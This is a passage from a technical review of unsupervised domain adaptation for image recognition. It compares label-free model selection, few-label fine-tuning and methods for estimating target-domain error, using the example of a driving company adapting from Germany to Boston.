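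The best score differs from study to study. It was ClassAMI for the strongest methods in 2022, V-measure in 2023 and circular validation in 2024. DEV was nearly useless in *SKADA-Bench*, but DEV-N, a version with normalised weights, was the best single score in a 2026 medical study described below. A developer working with a new pair of domains therefore has no score that is safe to use by default.

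None of these studies covers street-scene segmentation, and classification accuracy is not comparable with mIoU. Still, a selection loss of 2 to 6 points would have left most of the 16-point gains of 2021 and 2022 on GTA5→Cityscapes but could cancel much of the smaller gains of 2025. Street-scene networks are also sensitive to training choices, as the collapse of bicycle recognition in one Rein++ experiment showed.

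### Selection methods from 2024 to 2026

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 models to recognise Alzheimer's disease, pneumonia or glaucoma in images from a different hospital, scanner or group of patients. They tested ten adaptation methods and 13 scores for selecting a model on 11 transfers. When they selected models using target labels, adaptation averaged 84.5%, close to the supervised reference's 87.5%. When they used the selection scores instead, even the best score for each transfer left models 6.4 points short on average and 10.6 points short on the worst transfer. The researchers used target labels to identify that best score, so a hospital without them would probably lose more.

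For a fair comparison, researchers must choose the source-only model's settings and checkpoint without target labels, as they must for the adapted model. Xiong and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison on a transfer between two brain-scan datasets.

| Selected by | Source-only | Best adapted model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 88.2 | 93.2 | +5.0 |
| DEV-N | 80.9 | 85.7 | +4.8 |
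| Source loss | 81.2 | 84.4 | +3.2 |
| Information maximisation | 84.2 | 83.2 | −1.0 |
| Nuclear norm | 84.7 | 81.8 | −2.9 |

(The nuclear norm, like information maximisation, rewards predictions that are both confident and varied.)

With DEV-N, both models lost about 7 points, and the gain from adaptation shrank only slightly. With the last two scores, adaptation made performance worse. The results varied by several points between repetitions, so the exact figures are not reliable, but they show that an adapted model's score can fall even when adaptation still helps.

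*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026), by the same group (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues), proposes a selection method that combines the 13 scores. It uses each score to pick one checkpoint from each adaptation method, averages the picked checkpoints' predictions for every target image, and then chooses the single checkpoint that agrees best with this average. Over seven medical transfers, the shortfall against selection with target labels was 6.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the best individual score.

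Agreement is a sensible signal when the candidates make different mistakes. But if most of them label snow-covered sidewalk as road, the average will too, and a candidate that labels it correctly will score lower for disagreeing.

Object detectors are closer to what the company needs, and Yu and colleagues designed their Detection Adaptation Score for them. The method slightly perturbs a network's weights and measures how much the detected classes and boxes change, since stable output tends to go with good generalisation. It combines this with a measure of how well the features separate the classes and match across domains. Yu and colleagues report that the score picks a nearly optimal model without target labels.

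Some methods may win even when model selection favours their rivals. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) used the nuclear norm to choose its own models and compared them with rivals chosen by target accuracy. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, its average accuracy was still 12.4% higher than that of the best rival, which is good evidence for the method.

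### Weak baselines in object detection

*Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) found a problem in the published gains for object detectors similar to the one in classification. The adapted detectors used strong image alterations during training and averaged their weights over time. Both techniques improve a detector without any target data, but the source-only models usually didn't use them.

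When Kay and colleagues applied the same techniques to the source-only model, its average precision on Foggy Cityscapes (Cityscapes images with artificial fog) rose by 7.2 points, although it was trained without any foggy images. The supervised reference gained 2.6 points. Earlier papers would have credited much of the source-only model's improvement to adaptation.

The researchers then reimplemented five leading methods with the same network and training settings. On a benchmark that transfers car detection from video game images to Cityscapes, all five scored below the source-only model. Only their new method, ALDI++, scored above it. No method beat the supervised reference on any of the three benchmarks in this comparison, although several papers had claimed to do so.

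Adaptation still helped in other cases. ALDI++ came within 0.4 points of the supervised reference on Foggy Cityscapes and within 0.9 points on sonar images of salmon from a different river. But both results depend on the network. With a stronger network, the source-only model came closer to the supervised reference, and only ALDI++ and MIC still beat the source-only model on Foggy Cityscapes.

The comparison also shows that self-training helped more than adversarial alignment, and that combining the two added little. On Foggy Cityscapes, average precision rose from 59.1 with source-only training to 61.7 with adversarial alignment alone, 63.7 with self-training alone, and 63.9 with both.

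All of these figures, including those for ALDI++, come from models chosen using labelled target images. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results an upper bound on what adaptation can achieve.

### Foundation models on real shifts

In the street-scene results, networks that started from DINOv2 had less to gain from adaptation. Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with DINOv3 in *Who Needs Labels?*, using shifts that arise in scientific work. The wildlife task uses images from new camera locations, the satellite task is scored by accuracy in the worst-performing group, and the microscopy task is to locate proteins in cells. Training for DANN and another alignment method, CORAL, also used unlabelled test images.

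| Model | Wildlife (F1) | Satellite (worst-group accuracy) | Microscopy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv3 with a small trained classifier | 51.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| DINOv3 fine-tuned on source labels | 43.4 | 40.5 | 52.6 |
| DANN | 38.5 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| CORAL | 38.5 | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| FINO | 52.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

(F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found.)

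Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, alignment raised scores by more than 5 points on satellite images but lowered them by about 5 on wildlife images and by 2 to 12 on microscopy. On wildlife images, training a small classifier on top of a frozen DINOv3 beat both alignment methods by 13 points.

FINO, the group's own method, did best on all three tasks without using any test images. It continues DINOv3's label-free training on source images and also uses recorded facts about them, such as the region a satellite image shows or the antibody used on a microscope slide. The company's cars log comparable facts, the time and place of every frame, but the study includes no driving data.

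DANN and CORAL are also about ten years old, so these results are weak evidence about modern self-training. They do show that alignment can still do harm even when it starts from a current foundation model.

### When is target-label selection legitimate?

Researchers have a good reason to select models with target labels in experiments. If an adapted model scores badly after label-free selection, either the adaptation method or the selection score could be the cause. Selecting with target labels rules out the selection score and measures what the method could achieve. Musgrave and colleagues did this to find each method's upper limit. A method with a high limit becomes more useful whenever someone invents a better selection score.

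It can also give a fair comparison between adaptation methods, as long as every method and the source-only model get the same number of attempts. The final scores should come from target images not used in the selection, because otherwise some of the winner's lead will be luck.

Luck can raise the score of a selected model considerably when there are many candidates and few test images. In the brain-scan transfer, the researchers chose from 1,350 adapted checkpoints, and each of the five test groups contained about 78 people, so one extra correct diagnosis raised a group's score by roughly a percentage point. The chosen model scored 93.2%, compared with 90.9% for the supervised reference. At least part of that lead probably comes from taking the highest of so many noisy scores.

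Even a careful comparison may not show which method a company should use, because the ranking can change when there are no target labels to use for selection. In the 2022 digits test, when selection used target labels, DANN ranked first of the ten methods, at 92.2%, and ATDOC, a pseudo-labelling method, ranked ninth, at 60.4%. When selection used no target labels, ATDOC ranked first, at 58.7%, and DANN matched the source-only model.

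The defence also does not apply to the five papers in which the text names a label-free method but the code uses target labels. It does not support a claim that the company could expect the published accuracy in Boston, either. The published figure shows that the researchers had a good model among their candidates. The company would still need to find the good model among its own candidates, and even a correct ranking would not give it an error rate.

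Some papers avoid selection by using the same settings for every pair of domains. You et al. suspect that these settings were often chosen using target labels from one pair. This is a reasonable strategy for a company that has labelled data from a third place. For example, it could adapt from Germany to Pittsburgh, use Pittsburgh labels to choose the method and settings, and then use the same method and settings to adapt from Germany to Boston. The organisers of VisDA, a public adaptation contest, supplied a labelled validation domain for the same purpose. Ericsson et al. consider this fair, but warn that the best settings for one domain may not be the best for another.

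The remaining option is to label a few target images and say so. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) describes model selection as an unresolved problem, tunes its settings on a separate validation set, and cites a recent study in which researchers hand-labelled 300 target samples for tuning. Musgrave and colleagues, like You and colleagues, would train on such labels instead. That may be the best way to improve the network, but labels used for training can't independently check which candidate to deploy.

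## How few target labels does it take to match adaptation?

A company with a few labelled Boston images could tune an adapted network with them or train on them directly. Wang and colleagues compared the two uses in *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*. They expect some target labels to exist anyway, because somebody has to check the network before deployment. A proxy, such as the results of a later task that relies on the segmentation, might replace labelled images in this check, but they expect this to work in only a few cases.

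The study used six adaptation methods from 2018 to 2020, all with the same older type of network, to adapt from GTA5 or SYNTHIA to Cityscapes. It split the 500 Cityscapes validation images into 400 for scoring and a pool of 100, from which it drew between 1 and 100 labelled images. It averaged the results over 30 random splits.

The researchers used the labelled images only to choose the settings for the adaptation methods. For fine-tuning, they trained the source-trained network for another 2,000 steps on the same labelled images, without using any unlabelled ones.

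### Tuning or training

Some of the methods were very sensitive to their settings. On GTA5→Cityscapes, AdvEnt, an adversarial method, scored from 6.9 to 43.7 mIoU depending on its learning rate and training length. AdaptSegNet ranged from 10.1 to 42.2. A network of this type scores about 37 without adaptation, so badly chosen settings would have been much worse than not adapting at all. CBST, which uses self-training, stayed between 45.3 and 46.9.

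Very few labels were enough to avoid the bad settings. On average, settings chosen with one labelled image reached at least 95% of the best achievable score, and those chosen with five reached about 98% or more. So few images can probably rank the candidate settings because one Cityscapes image contains about two million pixels.

The next table compares fine-tuning with IAST, the best of the six adaptation methods.

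| Labelled images | GTA5: fine-tuning | GTA5: IAST | SYNTHIA: fine-tuning | SYNTHIA: IAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7 | 49.5 | 30.1 | 45.9 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 50.1 | 42.8 | 49.4 |
| 10 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 46.7 | 50.4 |
| 50 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 58.3 | 50.7 |

With five labelled images, fine-tuning from GTA5 roughly matched the second-best adaptation method, and it overtook IAST at around 40 images. Going from 5 images to 100 raised IAST's score by 0.4 points and fine-tuning's by 10.3. Beyond the first few images, labels improved results far more when used for fine-tuning than when used to tune IAST. Labelling 50 images would take about 75 hours at the Cityscapes rate.

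A developer also has to decide when to stop fine-tuning, so Wang and colleagues ran a stricter version that reserved some of the labelled images for that decision. With 40 images for training and 10 for choosing the checkpoint, fine-tuning scored 51.9, still ahead of IAST at 50.4.

The comparison was unfair to fine-tuning because only the adaptation methods had the unlabelled images. It was probably also unfair to adaptation, because the labelled images came from the same cities as the scored images, while the adaptation methods trained on images of other cities. Cityscapes was the only target dataset, although the researchers expect their conclusion to hold elsewhere. The most serious limit is the age of the methods, since DAFormer had already reached 68.3 without target labels, far above anything in the table.

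### Better adaptation moves the crossover

*The Last Mile to Supervised Performance* (Morales-Brotons, Chrysos and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains on labelled source images, a few labelled target images and the remaining target images without labels. A teacher network supplies pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images, as in DAFormer. Another loss uses the labelled target pixels to pull the features of each class together and push different classes apart.

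With the same type of network as the 2022 study, the best adaptation method without target labels scored 57.4 on GTA5→Cityscapes, and training on all 2,975 target labels gave 67.0.

| Training data | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled target images only | 41.2 | 46.5 | 52.7 | 60.4 |
| With labelled source images | 52.4 | 54.3 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| With unlabelled target images too (full method) | 64.3 | 66.0 | 67.3 | 68.3 |

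With 50 labels, the full method was 6.9 points above the best label-free adaptation and 2.7 below full supervision. But the method in the middle row, which is closest to plain fine-tuning, did not pass 57.4 until it had 200 labelled images. The crossover moved from about 40 images to almost 200, mostly because the competing adaptation method was better.

The method also worked when adapting from GTA5 to another target, BDD, a dataset of American streets. There, 100 labels raised its score from 43.1 to 52.5, compared with 55.8 for full supervision. The researchers did not retune any settings for this test.

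The result was weaker on DAFormer's more modern network, where DAFormer scored 68.3 without target labels. With 50 labels, an extended version of DAFormer scored 66.2 and the new method 68.2, so neither improved on that score. With 100 labels, the new method reached 71.4, still well short of the 77.6 for full supervision. Morales-Brotons and colleagues point out that this network easily overfits to common classes and that their method lacks DAFormer's safeguards against this.

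### Does it matter which images people label?

In active domain adaptation, an algorithm chooses the target images, or parts of images, that people label. In *Iterative Loop Method Combining Active and Semi-Supervised Learning*, Guan and Yuan (2023) rank whole images by the network's average uncertainty over their pixels. People then correct the network's labels for the most uncertain images.

With 30 randomly chosen labelled images, the network scored 70.0 on GTA5→Cityscapes. Adding 35 images chosen by uncertainty raised this to 75.0, and adding 120 instead raised it to 76.1, compared with 80.3 with all the target labels. Training only on about 150 randomly chosen labelled images gave 59.3. Learning from the unlabelled images as well, with pseudo-labels and a contrastive loss, added 11.3 points, and choosing the labelled images by uncertainty added another 5.5.

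Other methods select pixels to label. Humes and colleagues label 5% of the target pixels and reach 78.2 on the same benchmark. They chose 5% by comparing scores on Cityscapes, the same dataset they report results on, so the 78.2 may be slightly inflated. It is also unclear how much work this saves. Guan and Yuan object that annotators draw outlines around objects and have no practical tool for labelling scattered pixels.

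In 2026 Yan and colleagues returned to whole images with TC-ADA, which picks them one at a time. Each candidate gets the score

score = distance × density × rare-class weight

The distance is between the candidate's DINOv3 features and those of the nearest image already chosen, which discourages near-duplicates. The density term is low for images that resemble no others. The last term is high if an already adapted network confidently finds rare classes in the image. In the 25 images the method chose from ACDC, the share of pixels belonging to rare classes, such as riders and bicycles, was 5.2 times as high as in the whole collection, compared with 1.4 times for random images.

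Yet randomly chosen images did almost as well. With 46 labels on GTA5→Cityscapes, random selection averaged 80.1 and the algorithm 80.6. With 25 labels on Cityscapes→ACDC, the scores were 76.9 and 77.7. These gains are much smaller than the 5.5-point gain from 2023, perhaps because a network that starts from DINOv3 has less to learn from difficult images. The mean over 19 classes could also hide a larger benefit for rare classes. Still, a company that picked its Boston images at random would apparently lose little average accuracy.

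### The crossover with foundation models

The same experiments are the best evidence on whether a few labels still beat adaptation when the network starts from a vision foundation model. On GTA5→Cityscapes, a mid-sized DINOv3 network scored 69.8 without adaptation, 77.1 with label-free adaptation and 82.5 with all the target labels. Yan and colleagues then tested several methods with the same network and number of labelled images.

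| Method | 46 labels | 93 | 186 | 372 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 73.0 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| UniMatchV2 with source images | 75.9 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| MADAv2 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| TC-ADA | 80.6 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 82.3 |

Labels can still beat label-free adaptation, but the number needed depends on how a method uses them. TC-ADA needed 46 images, two of its rivals needed up to 93, and HALO needed 372. On Cityscapes→ACDC, label-free adaptation scored 72.9. With 25 labels, TC-ADA reached 77.7, level with full supervision, while these three rivals scored between 70.3 and 72.7. The researchers adapted the rivals to their own network, and the original developers might have got better results.

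Using some target labels does not guarantee a higher score than using none. *SemiDAViL* (Basak and Yin, 2025), another recent method, uses a model trained on images and text to help align the domains. With 100 target labels it scored 71.1, lower than the DINOv3 network scored without any.

The evidence on plain fine-tuning is thinner. Starting from the same synthetic data, Englert and colleagues got 83.0 with 186 labels and no adaptation, and 81.5 with adaptation and no labels, so fewer than 186 labelled images are enough to match adaptation there. Fine-tuning without any source data needs more labels. Yan and colleagues trained a mid-sized DINOv2 network on 372 labelled images alone and reached 79.9, barely above the 79.1 that VFM-UDA++ reached from GTA5 with a similar network and no target labels. Neither group tried plain fine-tuning with only a few dozen images, so the 2022 figure of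 about 40 has no direct equivalent for foundation models.

Labelling also adds less than it used to. With 46 labels, TC-ADA gained 3.5 points over adaptation without them, closing about two-thirds of the remaining gap to full supervision. Whether that gain is worth some 70 hours of labelling depends on which errors it removes, though 70 hours is very little work for a company about to put cars on public streets.

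### Why labels and adaptation work best together

Yan and colleagues added data in stages on ACDC, using 100 labelled images and three networks, which shows what each kind of data contributes. One of the networks, PIDNet-S, is small enough to run in real time, which matters in a car.

| Network | 100 labels only | With unlabelled target images | TC-ADA (with source images too) | All 1,600 labels |
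|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, large | 76.3 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
| DINOv2, mid-sized | 70.8 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| PIDNet-S | 51.8 | 55.8 | 63.5 | 64.6 |

The unlabelled and source images added 4 points for the strongest network and almost 12 for the smallest. When the small network also trained on pseudo-labels from the large one, it reached 66.8, more than it had scored with all the target labels.

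Morales-Brotons and colleagues suggest an explanation. Unlabelled images help a network sort target pixels into compact groups with similar features, and a few labels are then enough to identify the groups. If the network has grouped Boston's brick sidewalks together but labelled them as road, more unlabelled video would only reinforce the mistake. One labelled image could correct it, and self-training could then spread the correction to thousands of other frames.

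Labels can also supply classes that the source lacks, as SYNTHIA lacks trucks and trains. Guan and Yuan's network reached an IoU of 51.6 for trucks and 48.6 for trains with 30 labelled Cityscapes images, and 74.7 and 59.9 with 65 images.

A network trained on only a few labelled images can also overfit, because it sees the same scenes repeatedly. In one version of TC-ADA, adding an ordinary training loss on the 46 labelled images lowered the score from 79.4 to 78.6. The method does better when it pastes objects from those images into unlabelled ones and gives the ordinary loss less weight.

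Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, derive a similar result mathematically for linear models. Suppose a model uses d = 1,000 features, and the shift between domains affects it in only r = 5 directions. Source data and unlabelled target data can identify everything the domains share, so the target labels only have to determine a small correction. For three kinds of shift, they prove that the number of target labels needed grows with r, whereas the number needed to train from scratch grows with d.

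The result depends on the shift being simple. If the domains can differ in arbitrary ways, a few labels are not enough, even with unlimited source and unlabelled data. For cases where a developer may not know which kind of shift applies, Ha and Chen fine-tune several differently adapted models and choose among the results with a small labelled validation set. The number of extra labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting models. Street-scene networks are not linear, so the company can't use the theory to work out how many Boston images it needs, but the theory does suggest why the number could be small.

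### What is left for adaptation alone

Label-free adaptation is still useful while a company waits for labels, which can be slow to arrive even when the company can afford them. At the annotation rates reported for MUSES, the 23 MUSES images that TC-ADA used would take between 70 and 200 hours to label, depending on their difficulty. Several annotators could finish in a week, and the company could have an adapted network ready to test in the meantime.

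The labelling work also grows with the number of domains. If a company operated in 40 cities and wanted 50 labelled images from each city for each of four conditions (day, night, rain and snow), it would need 8,000 images and about 12,000 hours of work. It might reasonably label some of these combinations and use adaptation to train for the rest.

In medicine, labelling may require scarce specialists, and privacy rules can keep data from leaving a hospital. These rules can also block access to the source data, which makes a few target labels especially valuable. Guan and Yuan tested the effect of losing source data on street scenes. Using about 65 labelled target images, their method scored 72.5 with the source data and 70.4 without it. The best label-free method in their comparison scored 53.4 without source data.

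Adaptation is useful even to a company that has labels. For example, starting TC-ADA's training from an adapted network added 0.6 to 0.7 points in two tests.

### Labels that have to stay unused

The company cannot reuse its training or tuning images as its verification set, because the network's score on them would tend to be too high.

Holding labelled images back from training therefore lowers the score. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 images scored 55.9, while using 50 for training and 50 to choose the checkpoint scored 53.7. Neither half could have verified the result, because both had been used to produce the model. For verification, the researchers had 400 other labelled images, about ten times as many as fine-tuning needed to overtake IAST. At the Cityscapes rate, labelling those 400 would take about 600 hours.

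## Can accuracy in the target domain be estimated with no labels, or with few?

The company could save those 600 hours if it could estimate its network's error rate from unlabelled Boston video. Several methods can do this to within a few percentage points on standard test sets, but they usually underestimate the error rate, and they are least accurate when the target domain differs most from the source.

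### Ranking and measuring

A score can rank models correctly without giving their true error rates. Suppose three networks have true error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in Boston, and a score estimates these rates as 2%, 4% and 6%. The ranking is correct, but a company that relied on the 2% estimate would expect only a fifth of the real errors.

Many studies report only how well a score ranks cases by accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) uses the nuclear norm to predict how one network's accuracy changes from one test set to another. On 95 artificially corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, the score accounted for about 98% of the variation in accuracy, averaged over six networks. With such a score, the company could find out whether its network is less accurate at night or in rain. It would need some labelled test sets to convert the score into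 an error rate.

For object detectors, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, alter the colours and apparent weather of an image several times and measure how well the detector's boxes overlap across the versions. The objects have not moved, so a good detector's boxes should stay in the same place. They compared two detectors on KITTI, using only images where the labels showed a clear winner. When the score produced a decision on two-thirds of these images, the decision was correct 75% of the time, rising to 95% when it produced a decision on only 36% of them. A company without labels would not know which images had a clear winner.

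Stability is also an imperfect sign of accuracy. In the simplified theory behind the score, a detector finds the only object in an image with probability p each time the image is altered. Two altered versions give the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 both for a detector that finds the object 90% of the time and for one that misses it 90% of the time. The actual score counts two empty outputs as zero agreement to avoid rewarding constant misses, but this also penalises a detector that correctly finds nothing in an empty street.

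### Average thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence (ATC), one of the best-known methods that produce an error rate. ATC uses the network's confidence, which is the probability the network gives to its chosen class.

Suppose the company's network classifies crops, small pieces of street images that each show one object. On 1,000 labelled German crops that it did not train on, it makes 80 mistakes, an error rate of 8%. The company finds the level that the network's confidence falls below on exactly 80 of these crops, say 0.83. These need not be the 80 crops that the network got wrong. If the network's confidence is below 0.83 on 1,400 of 10,000 unlabelled Boston crops, ATC predicts an error rate of 14% there.

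This works if confidence falls roughly as accuracy does, so it fails when the network is confidently wrong about something unfamiliar. Suppose 500 of the Boston crops show yellow school buses, which the German images lacked, and the network calls them trucks with a confidence of 0.97. These mistakes are all above the threshold, so the 14% estimate doesn't count them. If the estimate is otherwise right, the true error rate is 19%.

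Garg and colleagues saw the same weakness in their experiments. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for ATC and for the simplest method, which uses the network's average confidence as the estimate. Both methods use confidence values that the researchers first adjusted to match accuracy on source data.

| Test data | Average confidence | ATC |
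|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruption | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Objects, unfamiliar kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the rows for unfamiliar kinds, the classes stay the same but the test images show varieties missing from training, as with the school bus. On most of the study's other datasets, ATC's average gap was between 0.4 and 5.8 points. The gap on a single test set can be large even when the average is small, and the company has only one target, Boston.

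Garg and colleagues also studied a toy problem in which a classifier relies partly on a genuine cue and partly on a misleading one. ATC estimates accuracy exactly if only the misleading cue becomes less reliable in the target domain, but overestimates it if the strongest examples of the genuine cue disappear. Fog could plausibly remove the clearest pedestrian outlines in this way.

### Two Bostons with the same images

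Refining ATC cannot remove this problem entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined from labelled source data and unlabelled target data only if an assumption about the shift fixes the probability of each label for each target input. Without such an assumption, the same unlabelled images could have different labels, which would give the classifier different error rates.

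Suppose every crop shows either a clear figure or a dark shape, and the detector reports a pedestrian only for clear figures. All the clear figures are pedestrians. In Germany, 100 of the 600 dark shapes are also pedestrians, and the detector misses them. The company has 1,000 unlabelled crops from Boston, of which 160 show clear figures and 840 dark shapes. The table describes two possibilities for Boston.

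| Per 1,000 crops | Germany | First Boston | Second Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear figures, all pedestrians | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Dark shapes | 600 | 840 | 840 |
| Pedestrians among the dark shapes | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| Error rate | 10% | 14% | 4% |
| Share of pedestrians missed | 20% | 47% | 20% |

In the first Boston, a dark shape has a one in six chance of being a pedestrian, as in Germany, but the streets are darker, so more of the pedestrians look like dark shapes. In the second, one in five pedestrians looks like a dark shape, as in Germany, but there are fewer pedestrians and more posts and mailboxes.

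Importance weighting assumes the first situation and gives an error rate of 14%. A correction for label shift assumes the second and gives 4%. Each estimate is exactly right if its assumption holds and badly wrong in the other situation. The detector's outputs and confidence values are identical in both situations, so ATC, or any other method that uses only these data, must give the same estimate for both and be wrong about at least one. To find out which situation holds in Boston, the company would have to check what some of the dark shapes are.

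According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most estimation methods assume that the link between inputs and labels stays the same across domains. That assumption may well be reasonable for a new camera or a different time of day, but it is harder to defend for a new country, where both the objects and their frequencies change.

### Agreement between networks

Comparing several networks can give some warning that an estimate is unreliable. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) starts from an earlier finding about networks trained on the same source data. On many pairs of datasets, plotting the networks' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives almost a straight line, once both are on a suitable scale. With that line, one could estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but drawing it requires target labels.

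Baek and colleagues found that agreement often follows nearly the same line. Two networks agree on an image if they give it the same class, whether or not the class is right, so measuring agreement takes no labels. The method therefore fits the line to the agreement between pairs of networks and then applies it to accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For small photographs with artificial fog, the line fitted to agreement has a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 95% source accuracy has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the right-hand side is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to 88% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87%.

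The main advantage is that the company could check whether the pairs of networks fall on a line. On the foggy images they did, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit). R² was only 0.23 for images of tumour tissue from other hospitals and 0.42 for wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The estimates were off by about 5 points on these two datasets, compared with 1 to 4 points on most of the datasets where the pairs fell close to a line. ATC was off by about 12 points on both, with no sign that its estimates were unreliable.

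The method needs at least three networks. These can be checkpoints from a single training run, but the estimates were then slightly worse, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to foundation models and gives a question-answering dataset as another case where accuracy does not follow a line.

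This estimate depends on agreement and accuracy staying linked in the new domain. Baek and colleagues observed the link on more than 20 benchmarks but did not derive it from theory, and it could fail to hold if all the networks made the same new mistake. For example, if they all labelled school buses as trucks, they would agree completely on the school buses while being wrong. Networks adapted to the same Boston video could be especially likely to share mistakes, because similar pseudo-labels would push them towards the same answers.

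### A bound from disagreement

For a safety argument, an upper bound on the error rate would be more useful. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) obtain such a bound in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* by looking for the worst plausible set of Boston labels.

They train a second classifier, the critic, on the network's own features or outputs. The critic learns to agree with the network on German images and disagree with it as much as possible on Boston images. If a simple critic can do both, then a simple rule that fits the German data would make the network wrong about much of Boston, and nothing in the unlabelled images rules that rule out. If no critic succeeds, the network is more likely to be right. The bound is

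target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + sampling margin

Suppose the network's source error is 8% and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of German crops and 21% of Boston crops. With 10,000 crops from each place, and allowing a 1% chance of an unrepresentative sample, the margin is 3.4 points. The bound on the Boston error is then 8 + (21 − 3) + 3.4 = 29.4%.

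The bound assumes that the correct Boston labels disagree with the network no more than the critic does, after allowing for source disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this plausible because only the critic is trained to disagree with the network. They tested the bound on 11 image datasets with source-only and adapted networks. In the table, an estimate is "safe" if the true error did not exceed it.

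| Method | Average gap, aligned networks | Average gap, other networks | Safe estimates, aligned networks | Safe estimates, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.8 | 10.6 | 2% | 12% |
| ATC | 8.4 | 6.7 | 18% | 30% |
| Disagreement bound, from outputs | 9.4 | 15.0 | 75% | 99% |
| Disagreement bound, from features | 19.2 | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |

ATC gave the closest estimates for the other networks, but it underestimated the error in 70% of cases. The disagreement bound almost never underestimated these networks' error, but it did overstate it. A bound of 29% for a network whose true error is 14% would be correct, but few people would use the network in a car on that evidence.

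Every estimate in the table except the loosest became less safe for the aligned networks, which were trained with DANN or a similar method. Alignment removes the differences between source and target features that let a critic agree with the network in one domain and disagree with it in the other. If the features match perfectly, the critic must disagree equally often in both domains, and the bound shrinks to the source error plus the sampling margin. In Zhao and colleagues' example, where alignment is perfect but the classes are swapped, the bound would be close to zero even though the network is always wrong in the target domain.

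Disagreement is a count, which gradient-based training cannot maximise directly, so Rosenfeld and Garg trained the critic on a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with more than two classes, this substitute can lead to a critic that disagrees less than it could, even with unlimited data. The bound is then too low and may be false.

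The researchers' own training loss avoids the problem in theory, and with it they found at least as much disagreement as with the old loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. But when they set a very small allowed risk of failure, as a company that wanted 99% confidence would, the bounds failed more often than allowed with either loss.

### Lanes, radar and segmentation

Researchers tested the error estimates and bounds above mainly on image classification. Estimating a detector's accuracy is harder because the number of outputs varies, and an empty output can mean that nothing was there or that the detector missed everything. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for lane detection. It trains a small network on labelled source images to predict the lane detector's F1 score from features of the detected lanes and features of the whole image, which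 come from a pretrained model. When the detector reports no lanes, the image features can still indicate whether the road probably has some.

On driving data with changes of scene, weather and time of day, the estimated F1 scores were off by 0.117 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This error was smaller than that of any of the five methods Wu and colleagues borrowed from image classification, including ATC. But with an error that large, a detector with an estimated F1 score of 0.80 could easily have a true score of 0.68. The rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.73, so the method may be more useful for finding conditions where a detector does poorly than for certifying that it is good enough.

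*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates of the error rate were within 0.1 of the true value. The method uses the class frequencies in the training labels as its reference, so changes in the detector's predictions affect it less than they affect average confidence. But an error of up to 0.1 is too large if the company needs to show that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a hundred.

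In segmentation, if most pixels are background, even a poor network has an overall accuracy close to 100%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore estimate scores for each class separately with a tool called MOVAL. Ordinary calibration applies one threshold or correction to every class, which suits common classes but gives poor estimates for rare ones. MOVAL fits a separate correction for each predicted class on labelled source data, then averages several such estimates.

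On medical scans from other scanners and hospitals, and on artificially altered scans, the estimated F1 scores were off by an average of 3.4 points for two-dimensional images and 7.7 for three-dimensional ones, compared with 7.1 and 16.1 for the best existing methods. Segmenting heart and brain scans is at least closer to segmenting street scenes than classifying photographs with a single label is.

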